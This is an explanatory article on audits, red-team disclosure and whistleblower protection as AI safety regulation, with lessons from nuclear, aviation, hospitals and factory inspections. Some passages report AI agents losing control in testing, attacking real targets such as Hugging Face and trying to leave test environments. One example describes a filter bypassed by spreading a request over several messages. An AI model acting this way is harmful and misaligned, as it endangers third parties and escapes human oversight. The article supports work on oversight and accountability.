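# Independent audits, published red-team results and whistleblower protection as regulatory tools for AI safety

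## The three tools and what safety culture means

Independent audits, published red-team results and whistleblower protection are three duties that lawmakers have placed, or propose to place, on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). An audit duty requires a developer to let outsiders check its safety work. A publication duty requires it to report the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make its models fail or cause harm. Whistleblower protection forbids it to punish workers who report dangers. Most of these rules concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Older industries have comparable tools, such as safety audits and protected reporting in aviation and published crash tests in car making.

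A developer knows far more about its models than regulators, customers or the public do. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) reports that much of the testing at three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, still takes place inside the companies. A developer also knows about its own near misses, events that could have caused an accident but did not. Outsiders seldom hear of these because there was no accident to prompt questions.

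California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of the gap. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and has published a technical report and a separate independent one, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

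The developer also gains by moving fast. In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1998) cites estimates that very safe oil exploration projects returned 8% or less, moderately risky ones about 12%, and risky ones up to 15%. Perhaps only a thin margin separated the risky projects from wholly unacceptable danger. These figures apply only to oil, but a developer faces the same kind of choice when it weighs two more months of testing against a rival's release.

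*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. California's frontier AI law of 2025 therefore lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk practices. The companies disclose the evidence behind these practices, and public bodies check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had called this approach "trust but verify". Audits, published test results and whistleblower protection are all ways to verify what companies claim.

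### Safety culture

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, complained about missing information and also blamed OpenAI's internal culture, which he said "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Culture is a vague accusation, and the nuclear industry spent some years trying to define the idea more precisely.

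The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. The term spread before people agreed on its meaning, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues receive the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". The IAEA's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, is almost the same. In plainer words, safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine what people in an organisation do when safety conflicts with speed or cost.

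Chernobyl shows what the group meant. In Reason's account, the fatal experiment was meant to improve the reactor's safety, and other power stations had declined to run it because it required bypassing safety systems. Chernobyl's managers agreed to run it because a successful test would bring them credit. The operators had recently won an award for delivering the most electricity to the grid. When the test began to go wrong, they switched off one safety system after another to try to finish it. In its updated findings, published in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), INSAG put more of the blame on the reactor's design but still counted poor safety culture among the underlying causes.

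Reason also explains why culture matters so much in systems with many safeguards. He pictures each safeguard as a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. This rarely happens by chance, but a poor culture opens holes in all the slices and leaves known holes unrepaired. An AI developer that relies on an isolated test environment, automatic monitoring and human review has three slices. If the people who maintain them are all rushed, the safeguards are less independent than they look on paper.

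For practical purposes, Reason equates a safe culture with an informed one, in which the people who run a system know how it might fail. Serious accidents are too rare to teach them this, so they have to learn it from near misses and small errors, which he calls "free lessons". That requires a *reporting culture*, in which people admit their own slips. They do so more readily when their names are kept confidential, the office that collects the reports cannot discipline anyone, filing a report is easy, and useful feedback comes quickly. Above all, they have to trust the people who receive the report.

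Trust in turn requires a *just culture*, which Reason (2000) describes as a shared understanding of which acts deserve blame. His 1998 paper gives the example of three technicians who each miss a crack in an aircraft's fuselage during a night inspection. The first used the proper work stand and bright lights. The second walked underneath with a flashlight to save effort. The third also used a flashlight, but he did so because the stand was broken, there were no lights, the shift was short-staffed and the aircraft was about to leave. Only the second deserves blame. The third also broke the rules, but the company is mostly responsible for his shortcut.

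The last element is a *learning culture*, in which the organisation draws the right conclusions from its reports and changes what it does. Reason thinks the important difference between companies is how they treat the weaknesses they already know about. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers had noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in Singapore, but something else always seemed more pressing.

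### What a law can and cannot change

No statute can order people to be alert or to care. INSAG says that good practices are necessary but not enough if staff carry them out mechanically. It also expected every organisation that read its description of a good safety culture to reply that it already did this.

Reason separates the culture that an organisation *is* (the beliefs and values of its members) from the culture that it *has* (its structures, controls and policies). A law can directly change only the structures and controls. It can change what outsiders see, what the company gains or loses by its conduct, and what happens to a person who speaks up. This may help a good deal, because Reason thinks people who act differently for long enough can come to think differently. But a rule aimed at the wrong obstacle achieves little. Schein (2014), in a paper for an IAEA meeting, describes a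 campaign to make doctors wash their hands. Rules and persuasion did not raise the rate enough. Then someone sincerely asked the doctors why they did not wash, and learned that it was inconvenient and took time. One result was the easy-to-use dispensers now found throughout hospitals.

European regulators have tried to describe safety culture by its visible signs, most of which an outsider can check. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to foster a "healthy risk culture". According to ASIS International, the code's examples include leaders who set the tone, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and internal reporting channels that staff use and managers answer. Another example is telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

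People can produce the visible signs of safety without the substance. Reason describes how officers in the Royal Navy of the later nineteenth century won promotion by the shine of their ships. Crews took the watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept out water. Something milder may happen with AI audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, argues in the same report that strong legal requirements can stop companies from staging audits for show. Both could be right, depending on what the law requires auditors to examine.

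INSAG accepts discipline for gross negligence and repeated failure, but warns managers against sanctions that encourage people to conceal errors. A lawmaker who fines companies for every fault they disclose would likewise encourage them to conceal faults.

### Audit, evaluation, inspection, red teaming and whistleblowing

News reports often use these terms loosely, and a rule that confuses them may require the wrong thing. As an example, an invented developer is three weeks from releasing a model that can write and run software. Like other frontier developers, it has a safety framework, a published document that lists the severe risks the company tests for and what it will do about them. In the framework, the company promises that if a model can break into well-defended computer networks, it will release the model only with a filter that blocks requests to do this, and staff will read the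 filter's alerts every day.

An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The developer's staff give the model 100 practice break-ins and it completes 30, so the promise applies.

In **red teaming**, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. The developer hires hackers, who attack the filter for two weeks and discover that it misses a forbidden request if the user spreads it over several messages. (The weakness is realistic: Kumari notes that a model may answer properly at first and give harmful information after a user gradually changes the context.)

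In an **audit**, an outside party checks whether a company's safety controls exist, work and match a stated standard. The auditor may use evaluations but also examines the company. Here the audit firm confirms that the filter the hackers attacked is the one the company will release. It then asks for the alert records of an earlier model covered by the same promise and finds that nobody opened them on 12 of the last 50 days, which no test of the new model would have revealed.

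An **inspection** is a check by public officials with legal powers. An inspector might read the same records as an auditor, but could demand them if the company refused and, if the law allows it, order the company to delay the release. An auditor normally works under a contract and can only report its findings.

**Whistleblowing** is a worker's report of danger or wrongdoing to a manager, an authority or the public. Suppose an engineer at the company knows that her manager removed the hackers' worst result from the summary before the auditor received it. She tells the head of safety, hears nothing, and writes to the regulator. If the company fires her for this, that is retaliation, which whistleblower laws prohibit. She is reporting someone else's decision because the routine channel failed, whereas Reason mainly had in mind people who use such a channel to report their own slips.

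Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

### Three routes to fewer incidents

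Any of these tools can prevent harm most directly by finding faults that the company then repairs. According to Reason, weaknesses that designers and managers leave behind can lie dormant for years until a regulator, an audit or an accident exposes them. Audits and whistleblower protection both prevent harm mainly by finding faults, and whistleblower protection can uncover things an auditor would not know to ask about, such as the missing result in the example. Finding a fault does not prevent harm if the company learns of it and does nothing, as Barings did.

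A tool can also work by *deterring neglect*. A company that expects an inspection may take more care beforehand, even if the auditor finds nothing. Jerry McNerney, the California senator who wrote one of the state's new laws on AI auditors, had this in mind when he spoke of putting companies "on notice", as quoted by Jefferson Public Radio. Publishing red-team results relies on deterrence more than audits do, because developers already use red teaming to find faults without any duty to publish. The duty adds an audience of customers, rivals, journalists and officials who can hold a poor result against the company. If nobody in that audience reacts, the deterrent is weak. Whistleblower protection also deters, since a manager who thinks of hiding a result has to consider that anyone who has seen it could report it.

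The remaining route is *spreading lessons*, so that what one company learns from a fault protects the customers of another. By contrast, Reason quotes the engineer Medvedev, who wrote that people in the Soviet nuclear industry did not tell each other about accidents at nuclear power stations for 35 years. Of the three tools, published red-team results are best suited to spreading lessons, provided that they describe how the attack worked. A second developer that reads about the split request can immediately try it on its own filter. Other companies learn nothing from an audit report that only the client sees, and a whistleblower's complaint usually concerns a single employer, so an agency or publisher has to pass on the lessons from both.

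The evidence for this last route is weaker than its intuitive appeal suggests. Dekker and Laursen cite a review of 58 studies of safety interventions in several industries. The review could barely demonstrate any effect on organisational learning because too many other influences were mixed in. This measurement problem does not show that lessons fail to spread, but it means that a lawmaker who counts on this route is relying mostly on argument.

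### Why the tools reached the agenda in 2026

Lawmakers had proposals for all three tools by mid-2025, when the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* predicted that California would turn its expert report into bills on disclosure, outside evaluation and whistleblowers. In 2026 AI agents under test attacked real targets, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attacks showed that weak controls inside a developer were a real danger. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to outside evaluation, and Jefferson Public Radio reported that nearly 30 countries had backed a joint call for it. In November OpenAI named four outside organisations that would assess its work, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a voluntary accord the company had signed at the White House. NPR's *OpenAI announces new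 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. By then the main dispute was over how much outsiders may see and who decides.

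## How to tell whether a safety rule has reduced incidents

Comparing the number of incidents before and after an audit duty or whistleblower law takes effect is an unreliable way to judge whether it worked. The count can rise even though companies have become safer, or fall even though the law had no effect. Much of the evidence on these tools comes from other industries and relies on before-and-after counts.

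### When more reports mean fewer incidents

Suppose AI developers have 100 incidents a year and their staff report 30% of them. A new law then protects people who report. The number of incidents falls to 80, but staff now report 60% of them, so the regulator receives 48 reports instead of 30. This is an example of *reporting bias*, because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to report as well as on how many incidents occur.

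Reported incidents can rise because reporting has increased, as happened in English hospitals. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety*, studied a national reporting system that began in 2003. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and about 1.09 million in a single year by 2013, largely because staff had become more willing to report and more hospitals were using the system. Yet the regulator was using each hospital's reporting rate to help judge its safety. Howell and colleagues found no significant link between these rates and hospital death rates. Reporting was somewhat higher where staff said their hospital encouraged it, and somewhat lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents. The researchers advised against using reporting rates to assess safety.

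A dangerous workplace can also look safe because workers are afraid to report injuries. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government audit suggesting that workers may leave up to two thirds of injuries unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus.

One way to correct for changes in reporting is to estimate the share of incidents that people report. An auditor could search a random sample of a developer's logs and check how many of the incidents in them had reached the regulator. If she finds 50 incidents and staff had reported 15, the share is 30%, and a total of 30 reports that year implies about 100 incidents. If the share is 60% the next year, 48 reports imply about 80 incidents, so incidents fell even though reports rose. Another way is to count only events that are hard to hide, such as deaths, but these are much rarer,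 so it is harder to tell a real change from chance.

### Why rare events take so long to count

If a rule cut serious incidents from an average of 10 a year to 7, the 30% improvement would be very hard to detect. Statisticians often model counts of rare, independent events with the *Poisson distribution*, in which the typical yearly variation is the square root of the average. With an average of 10, the count typically varies by about 3 in either direction, so a year with 7 incidents would be ordinary even if nothing had changed.

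Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives a formula for how much data a comparison needs. It uses two conventional standards. If the rule did nothing, there should be only a 5% chance of wrongly announcing a change, and if the rule worked as supposed, there should be an 80% chance of detecting it. On a bell curve these standards correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations. The formula compares the square roots of the two averages, because the square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about 0.25 whatever the average is. The number of years needed on each side is therefore

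2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ (difference between the square roots)²

The top line comes to 3.92, which the formula rounds to 4. For a fall from 10 to 7, this gives

4 ÷ (√10 − √7)² = 4 ÷ (3.162 − 2.646)² = 4 ÷ 0.267 ≈ 15

So the regulator needs about 15 years of data before the rule and 15 years after it. A rough check supports this. Over 15 years, the expected count is 150 incidents before the rule and 105 after, a gap of 45. Chance typically moves that gap by about 16 (the square root of 150 + 105), so the gap is 2.8 times the typical chance variation, as the two standards require. With only one year on each side, the expected gap is 3, which is smaller than the typical chance variation of about 4.

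Larger effects are easier to detect. If the rule halved incidents from 10 to 5 a year, a little under five years of data from both before and after the rule would be enough. Pooling companies also helps, since detecting a fall from 100 to 70 a year across an industry would take only 18 months of data from each period. But Columbia University warns that such results are ballpark estimates, and for AI they may be optimistic. A flaw in one model can affect every copy of it, so incidents may come in clusters. Counts then vary more than the Poisson distribution implies, and the comparison needs more data.

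A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. When no events have occurred in *n* years, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n* a year, so a developer with no serious incident in three years might still have a true rate of one a year. For the same reason, if a study of a few companies finds no effect, that is weak evidence that the rule failed.

### Other reasons for a difference

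Even with plenty of data, a difference in incidents may not be caused by the rule. A *selection effect* arises when safer organisations are more likely to volunteer for a scheme, which makes the scheme look useful even if it changes nothing. This could distort comparisons of airlines that passed a voluntary audit with airlines that did not. Selection can also make a scheme look less useful than it is, if companies with poor records seek a certificate to repair their reputations.

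A *matched comparison* reduces the problem by pairing each volunteer with a similar organisation that did not volunteer. Researchers often combine this with *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much each group changed. If injuries fall from 10 to 7 at certified factories and from 10 to 9 at matched factories, the estimated effect of certification is a reduction of 2, not 3. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) applied both methods to OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing workplace safety. American workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. With this difference taken into account, certification still appeared to reduce injury and illness cases by 20%.

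That result suggests a selection effect and a real benefit can exist together. But researchers can match only on what they can observe. If a factory gets a new manager who cares about safety, and she both applies for the certificate and replaces the worst machines, researchers will attribute some of the improvement from the new machines to the certificate. AI developers who invite outside evaluators may differ from those who refuse in similarly hidden ways.

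*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of an unusually bad year to be followed by a more normal one. It matters for safety laws because legislators tend to act after bad years. If AI agents cause fewer attacks in 2027 than in 2026, some of the drop might have happened without any new law.

British speed cameras show how much regression to the mean can distort the results. The authorities put cameras on roads that had recently had many collisions, and collisions then fell. *The effectiveness of speed cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviews an attempt to separate the cameras' effect from regression to the mean at 216 urban sites. With an allowance only for the long-term trend, the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions was 38.9% at sites with fixed cameras and 51.6% at sites with mobile ones. After a correction for regression to the mean, the estimates shrank to 23.5% and 17.6%.

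Allsop thinks the correction was probably too large and warns that the 216 sites were not typical of the country, but he also gives simpler evidence that the problem was real. In four areas, the camera sites had 757 serious collisions or casualties in the three years before the official "before" period. If they had followed the national trend, they would have had about 681 in the "before" period, but they had 910.

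The correction for regression to the mean used the *Empirical Bayes* method, which estimates a site's normal rate as a weighted average of its own record and the average for comparable sites. Suppose a company had 16 incidents in its bad year and similar companies average 10. With equal weights, its normal rate would be 13, so a later count of 12 is an improvement of 1, not 4. With only a handful of frontier developers, an AI regulator may not have enough similar companies to calculate an appropriate average.

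Incidents may also already be falling for other reasons when a rule takes effect. A programme in Michigan nearly eliminated bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care. Bion, Richardson and Hibbert (2013), in *Matching Michigan*, tried to repeat it in 223 English units. They staggered its introduction so that units still waiting to join served as a comparison. Infections fell significantly in both groups, probably because they were already falling across the country. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* puts the total fall in adult units at 60%. Someone who only compared infections before and after the programme could have credited it with the whole fall.

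*Explaining Matching Michigan* raises the possibility that some promising interventions work less well when repeated in new settings. Lawmakers therefore have reason to be cautious about applying any result from aviation to AI.

AI changes much faster than hospital care. In the year that an audit law takes effect, a developer may also release a new model, improve its monitoring and run twice as many agents. Regulators can account for the increase in use fairly easily by dividing incidents by a measure such as hours of agent activity, much as Howell and colleagues divided hospital reports by admissions. To separate the law's effect from the effects of the new model and better monitoring, regulators need to compare against some developers or systems that the law has not yet reached.

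### Drawing lots

*Random assignment* addresses selection, regression to the mean and simultaneous changes. If a lottery decides which workplaces are inspected, the two groups should be alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. They should be equally likely to have had an unusually high number of injuries beforehand, and new technology should affect both equally. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that were not selected. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries.

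Small effects are hard to detect even when inspections are assigned by lottery. The same three researchers later studied 13,251 of the more dangerous American workplaces, some of which federal inspectors had chosen at random. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%. If inspections had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff. A lottery also doesn't remove reporting bias. If an inspection makes a workplace record its injuries more carefully, the records will understate the improvement.

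Randomly choosing which of five or six frontier developers to audit would reveal little, but a regulator could randomize within each company. If a company has 60 internal systems that run AI agents, auditors could examine 30 chosen at random in the first year and the other 30 in the second. At the end of the first year, they could compare how many serious weaknesses remain in each group. The comparison would understate the audits' benefit if the same engineers look after both groups and apply what they learn to all 60 systems.

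### What to measure when accidents are too few

Regulators can also count something more common than incidents. The best substitutes have a proven link to harm, as speed does on the roads. Allsop describes a large body of research in which the number of people killed or seriously injured varies with at least the cube of average traffic speed. A 10% fall in speed should therefore cut that number by at least 27% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). Officials can measure speeds within days of installing a camera, instead of waiting years for enough deaths to compare. AI safety researchers have had far less time to establish such links, so their substitutes are more speculative.

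Near misses are an obvious measure because they are more common than harmful incidents. In the English hospital data, 70.3% of reported incidents caused no harm. But near misses are also easy to hide, which makes reporting bias worse. AI developers have an advantage because software can record every time an agent tries to leave its test environment, whether or not anyone reports it. These counts are comparable over time only if the monitoring stays the same, because a better monitor will catch more attempts and make the agents look worse.

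Regulators could also count the faults that auditors find, but this number rises when auditors look harder. The time a company takes to repair a known fault is more informative, particularly if Reason is right that companies differ mainly in how they treat weaknesses they already know about. The average repair time has to include faults that remain open. Otherwise, a company that repairs six easy faults within a week and leaves four hard ones open for a year could report an average of under seven days.

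Staff surveys try to measure the culture itself by asking how employees perceive their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. Researchers call these perceptions *safety climate*. A survey might ask whether a manager would delay a release if someone raised a concern. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (Cooper and Phillips, 2004) reported that researchers had struggled for 25 years to show a link between climate and safety performance. By contrast, *How it safety climate formed* (He, 2019) cites several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) and calls climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes.

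Surveys of safety climate predict later injuries, but only weakly on average. Beus and colleagues pooled 11 samples in which researchers surveyed groups of workers and then counted later injuries. The average correlation was −0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that injuries fall in perfect step as climate improves. Squaring it suggests that climate accounts for only about 6% of the differences in injuries between groups. The researchers expected the correlation to range from −0.65 to +0.18 across different settings, so in some workplaces the survey may predict nothing. The surveys also predicted less well when injuries were counted over a longer period, so a regulator would have to repeat them. Workers' view of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor among the survey topics.

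Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Beus and colleagues found that safety climate had a slightly stronger correlation with injuries before the survey (−0.29) than with injuries after it. People who have just seen a colleague hurt may think less of their employer's safety practices. However, an earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found a stronger link to later injuries (−0.33) than to past ones (−0.22). A poor score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a company, but it does not prove that the company is about to have an accident.

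These correlations come mostly from surveys that researchers ran for their own purposes. If a poor score could bring a fine or delay a release, managers would have a reason to coach their staff, and staff with bonuses or shares at stake would have a reason to give positive answers. The closest evidence is that workers hold back injury reports when they fear punishment or the loss of a reward. Survey answers would likely suffer in the same way, and the companies with the most to hide would probably distort them most. A regulator can lower the stakes by having an outside body run the survey, keeping individual answers confidential, and using low scores only to decide where auditors should look first. Confidentiality will be difficult in a safety team of six, whose manager can probably guess who wrote what.

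## What audits and inspections have done in other industries

Audits and inspections have reduced harm in some industries and made no measurable difference in others. The most useful evidence on why the results differ comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed how factories get their auditors and then measured how much pollution the factories released.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

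Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and sends a report to the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

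Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. They chose about half of the plants at random and put them under new rules for two years, while the others kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. It could no longer shop around for a lenient one.
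2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. At the old price, auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements they reported.
3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, typically about ten days later. The auditors knew about these *back-checks* but not when or where they would happen.
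4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, including 73% that were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors had apparently made up results that were legal but not suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant was obeying the law.

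The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors. Some dishonesty probably remained, because auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

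About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in wastewater. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

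The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. When a plant was over the limit by less than half, it did so in under 10%. The dirtiest plants therefore had good reason to cut their pollution once auditors reported it truthfully, but plants slightly over the limit had much less.

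The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is some separate evidence for paying auditors by accuracy, because the pollution they reported jumped when the bonuses began at the start of the second year, but not at the other plants. The researchers expect the parts to work best together. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win business if auditors were not randomly assigned.

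The new rules also did nothing about plants that avoided the audit. In both groups, roughly three plants in ten filed no report in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. Some claimed they were exempt. The researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were more likely to stay out. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they measured its effects over only two years. In a longer scheme, back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors.

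An AI regulator would find parts of this harder to copy. Two auditors could honestly disagree about whether a developer's staff take safety alerts seriously, whereas two people measuring pollution with the same equipment should get similar readings. A frontier developer also takes longer to understand than a textile plant, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex settings, where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works.

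The conflict of interest is common. The researchers said that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. Aviation has a related problem when a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff do part of the certification work, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Inspectors who arrive unannounced

Government inspectors avoid this conflict because the company neither chooses nor pays them, but their effect is hard to measure. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains that many inspections follow a recent accident or complaint, so inspected workplaces differ from uninspected ones, sometimes in ways researchers cannot observe.

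The California study of random inspections, which found about 9% fewer injuries at inspected workplaces, largely avoids this problem. It also found a 26% fall in the cost of injuries and no change in the companies' sales, employment or survival. But the study was not a full randomised experiment. California picked the companies for inspection at random, but Levine and colleagues did not know which other companies had been in the draw. They chose 409 similar companies for comparison, and some of these may have been selected but skipped, since inspectors had some discretion. A review by the US Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence as moderate.

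The later study of federal inspections used a complete lottery. The workplaces in it were among the most dangerous outside construction, with injury rates two to four times the national average. The 3% fall in serious injuries is an average across all the workplaces selected for inspection, but inspectors visited only about 80% of them. Arnold Ventures puts the fall at 4% for the workplaces they did visit, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. This figure is probably still too low, because inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within the following three years.

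*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version of the study, estimated a larger benefit of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a fall of 9%. The longer period and a different treatment of the comparison group may account for much of the difference. The researchers had committed in advance to the method behind the smaller estimate, which left them less room to choose a favourable analysis. The inspections were cheap on either estimate. Each cost the government about $3,400, or between $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury avoided, not counting what the companies spent on repairs.

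Neither estimate includes any deterrent effect on workplaces that inspectors never visited. According to the appendix by Johnson and colleagues, workplaces did not know they were on the federal target list until an inspector turned up unannounced. If the possibility of a visit made all of them more careful, the comparison would miss that effect because both groups would be affected equally.

The researchers also estimated that the government could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most. Inspecting those with the highest expected number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many. An AI regulator could similarly focus its audits on the riskiest systems, while still choosing some at random to learn whether the audits work.

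American hospitals provide evidence on how people behave during an inspection. The Joint Commission, their largest private accreditor, sends a team to each hospital unannounced every 18 to 36 months to observe it for about a week. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted in those weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Hospitals cannot choose when the visit happens, so the two groups of patients should be similar.

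The study covered 1.7 million patients at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others, a difference of about one death per 550 patients. At major teaching hospitals, the rates were 5.93% during inspections and 6.41% at other times. After adjusting for differences between patients, the estimated gap at those hospitals was 0.38 percentage points, though the data were compatible with anything from 0.03 to 0.74.

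Hospitals did not admit noticeably fewer patients during the visits, so they probably did not get better results by turning people away. The other outcomes Barnett and colleagues examined did not change significantly, so it is unclear what the hospitals did differently. Since the comparison includes the weeks after a visit, at least some of the benefit seems to have ended when the inspectors left. An auditor who spends a week at an AI developer may likewise see people at their most careful, and a short visit may not change how they work for the rest of the year.

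### Better controls without fewer accidents

Hospital accreditation as a whole has a weaker record than these visits might suggest. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 privately accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state officials reviewed. Patients at the accredited hospitals were no less likely to die, and only slightly less likely to return to hospital within 30 days for 15 common conditions (Commins, 2018, *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers*).

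Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told the Wall Street Journal that large, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation (quoted in Advisory Board, 2018). This should have made accreditation look better than it is, yet the accredited hospitals did not have notably better results. The study's main weakness is that it had no uninspected group. It compared private accreditors with state officials, so its results are compatible with both kinds of review saving lives, or with neither doing so.

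Pellegrini (2019) objected that the wider research is much more favourable. Of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, 135 were favourable to accreditation or certification and only 4 were negative. He also argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. The second point is reasonable, but the tally is less persuasive because it gives weak and strong studies equal weight and omits any unpublished disappointing results. According to a government summary of the work by Lam and colleagues, earlier research found that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did better on measures of care quality, though better scores on such measures do not guarantee that fewer patients die.

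Periodic car inspections look for worn brakes and other defects in individual cars. Fosser (1992), in *An experimental evaluation of the effects of periodic motor vehicle inspection*, randomly divided 204,000 cars in Norway into three groups. Inspectors examined 46,000 cars every year for three years, 46,000 once, and 112,000 not at all. The inspected cars ended up in better technical condition, but the three groups had the same accident rates over four years.

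This null result is more informative than most because the experiment was so large. It could detect differences above 3%, according to wheelchair.ch's *L'efficacité du contrôle périodique des véhicules*. The experiment's main limitation is that Norway also had roadside inspections, so even the cars in the third group were subject to some checks. The experiment shows that regular appointments added little to roadside inspections, and a country without those inspections might get a different result.

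Norway nevertheless introduced an extensive inspection programme after 1995, under its treaty with the European Union. *Effects on accidents of periodic motor vehicle inspection in Norway* (Christensen and Elvik, 2007) evaluated the programme by linking an insurer's accident records to inspection results. Inspections greatly reduced the number of defects but had no effect on the accident rate, even though cars with defects had more accidents.

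These seemingly contradictory findings could all be true if defects and accidents have a common cause. A driver who ignores worn brakes may also drive too fast, and new brakes will not change how fast they drive. The statistical analysis covered an existing programme, so other factors might have hidden a small benefit, but its result agrees with the earlier experiment.

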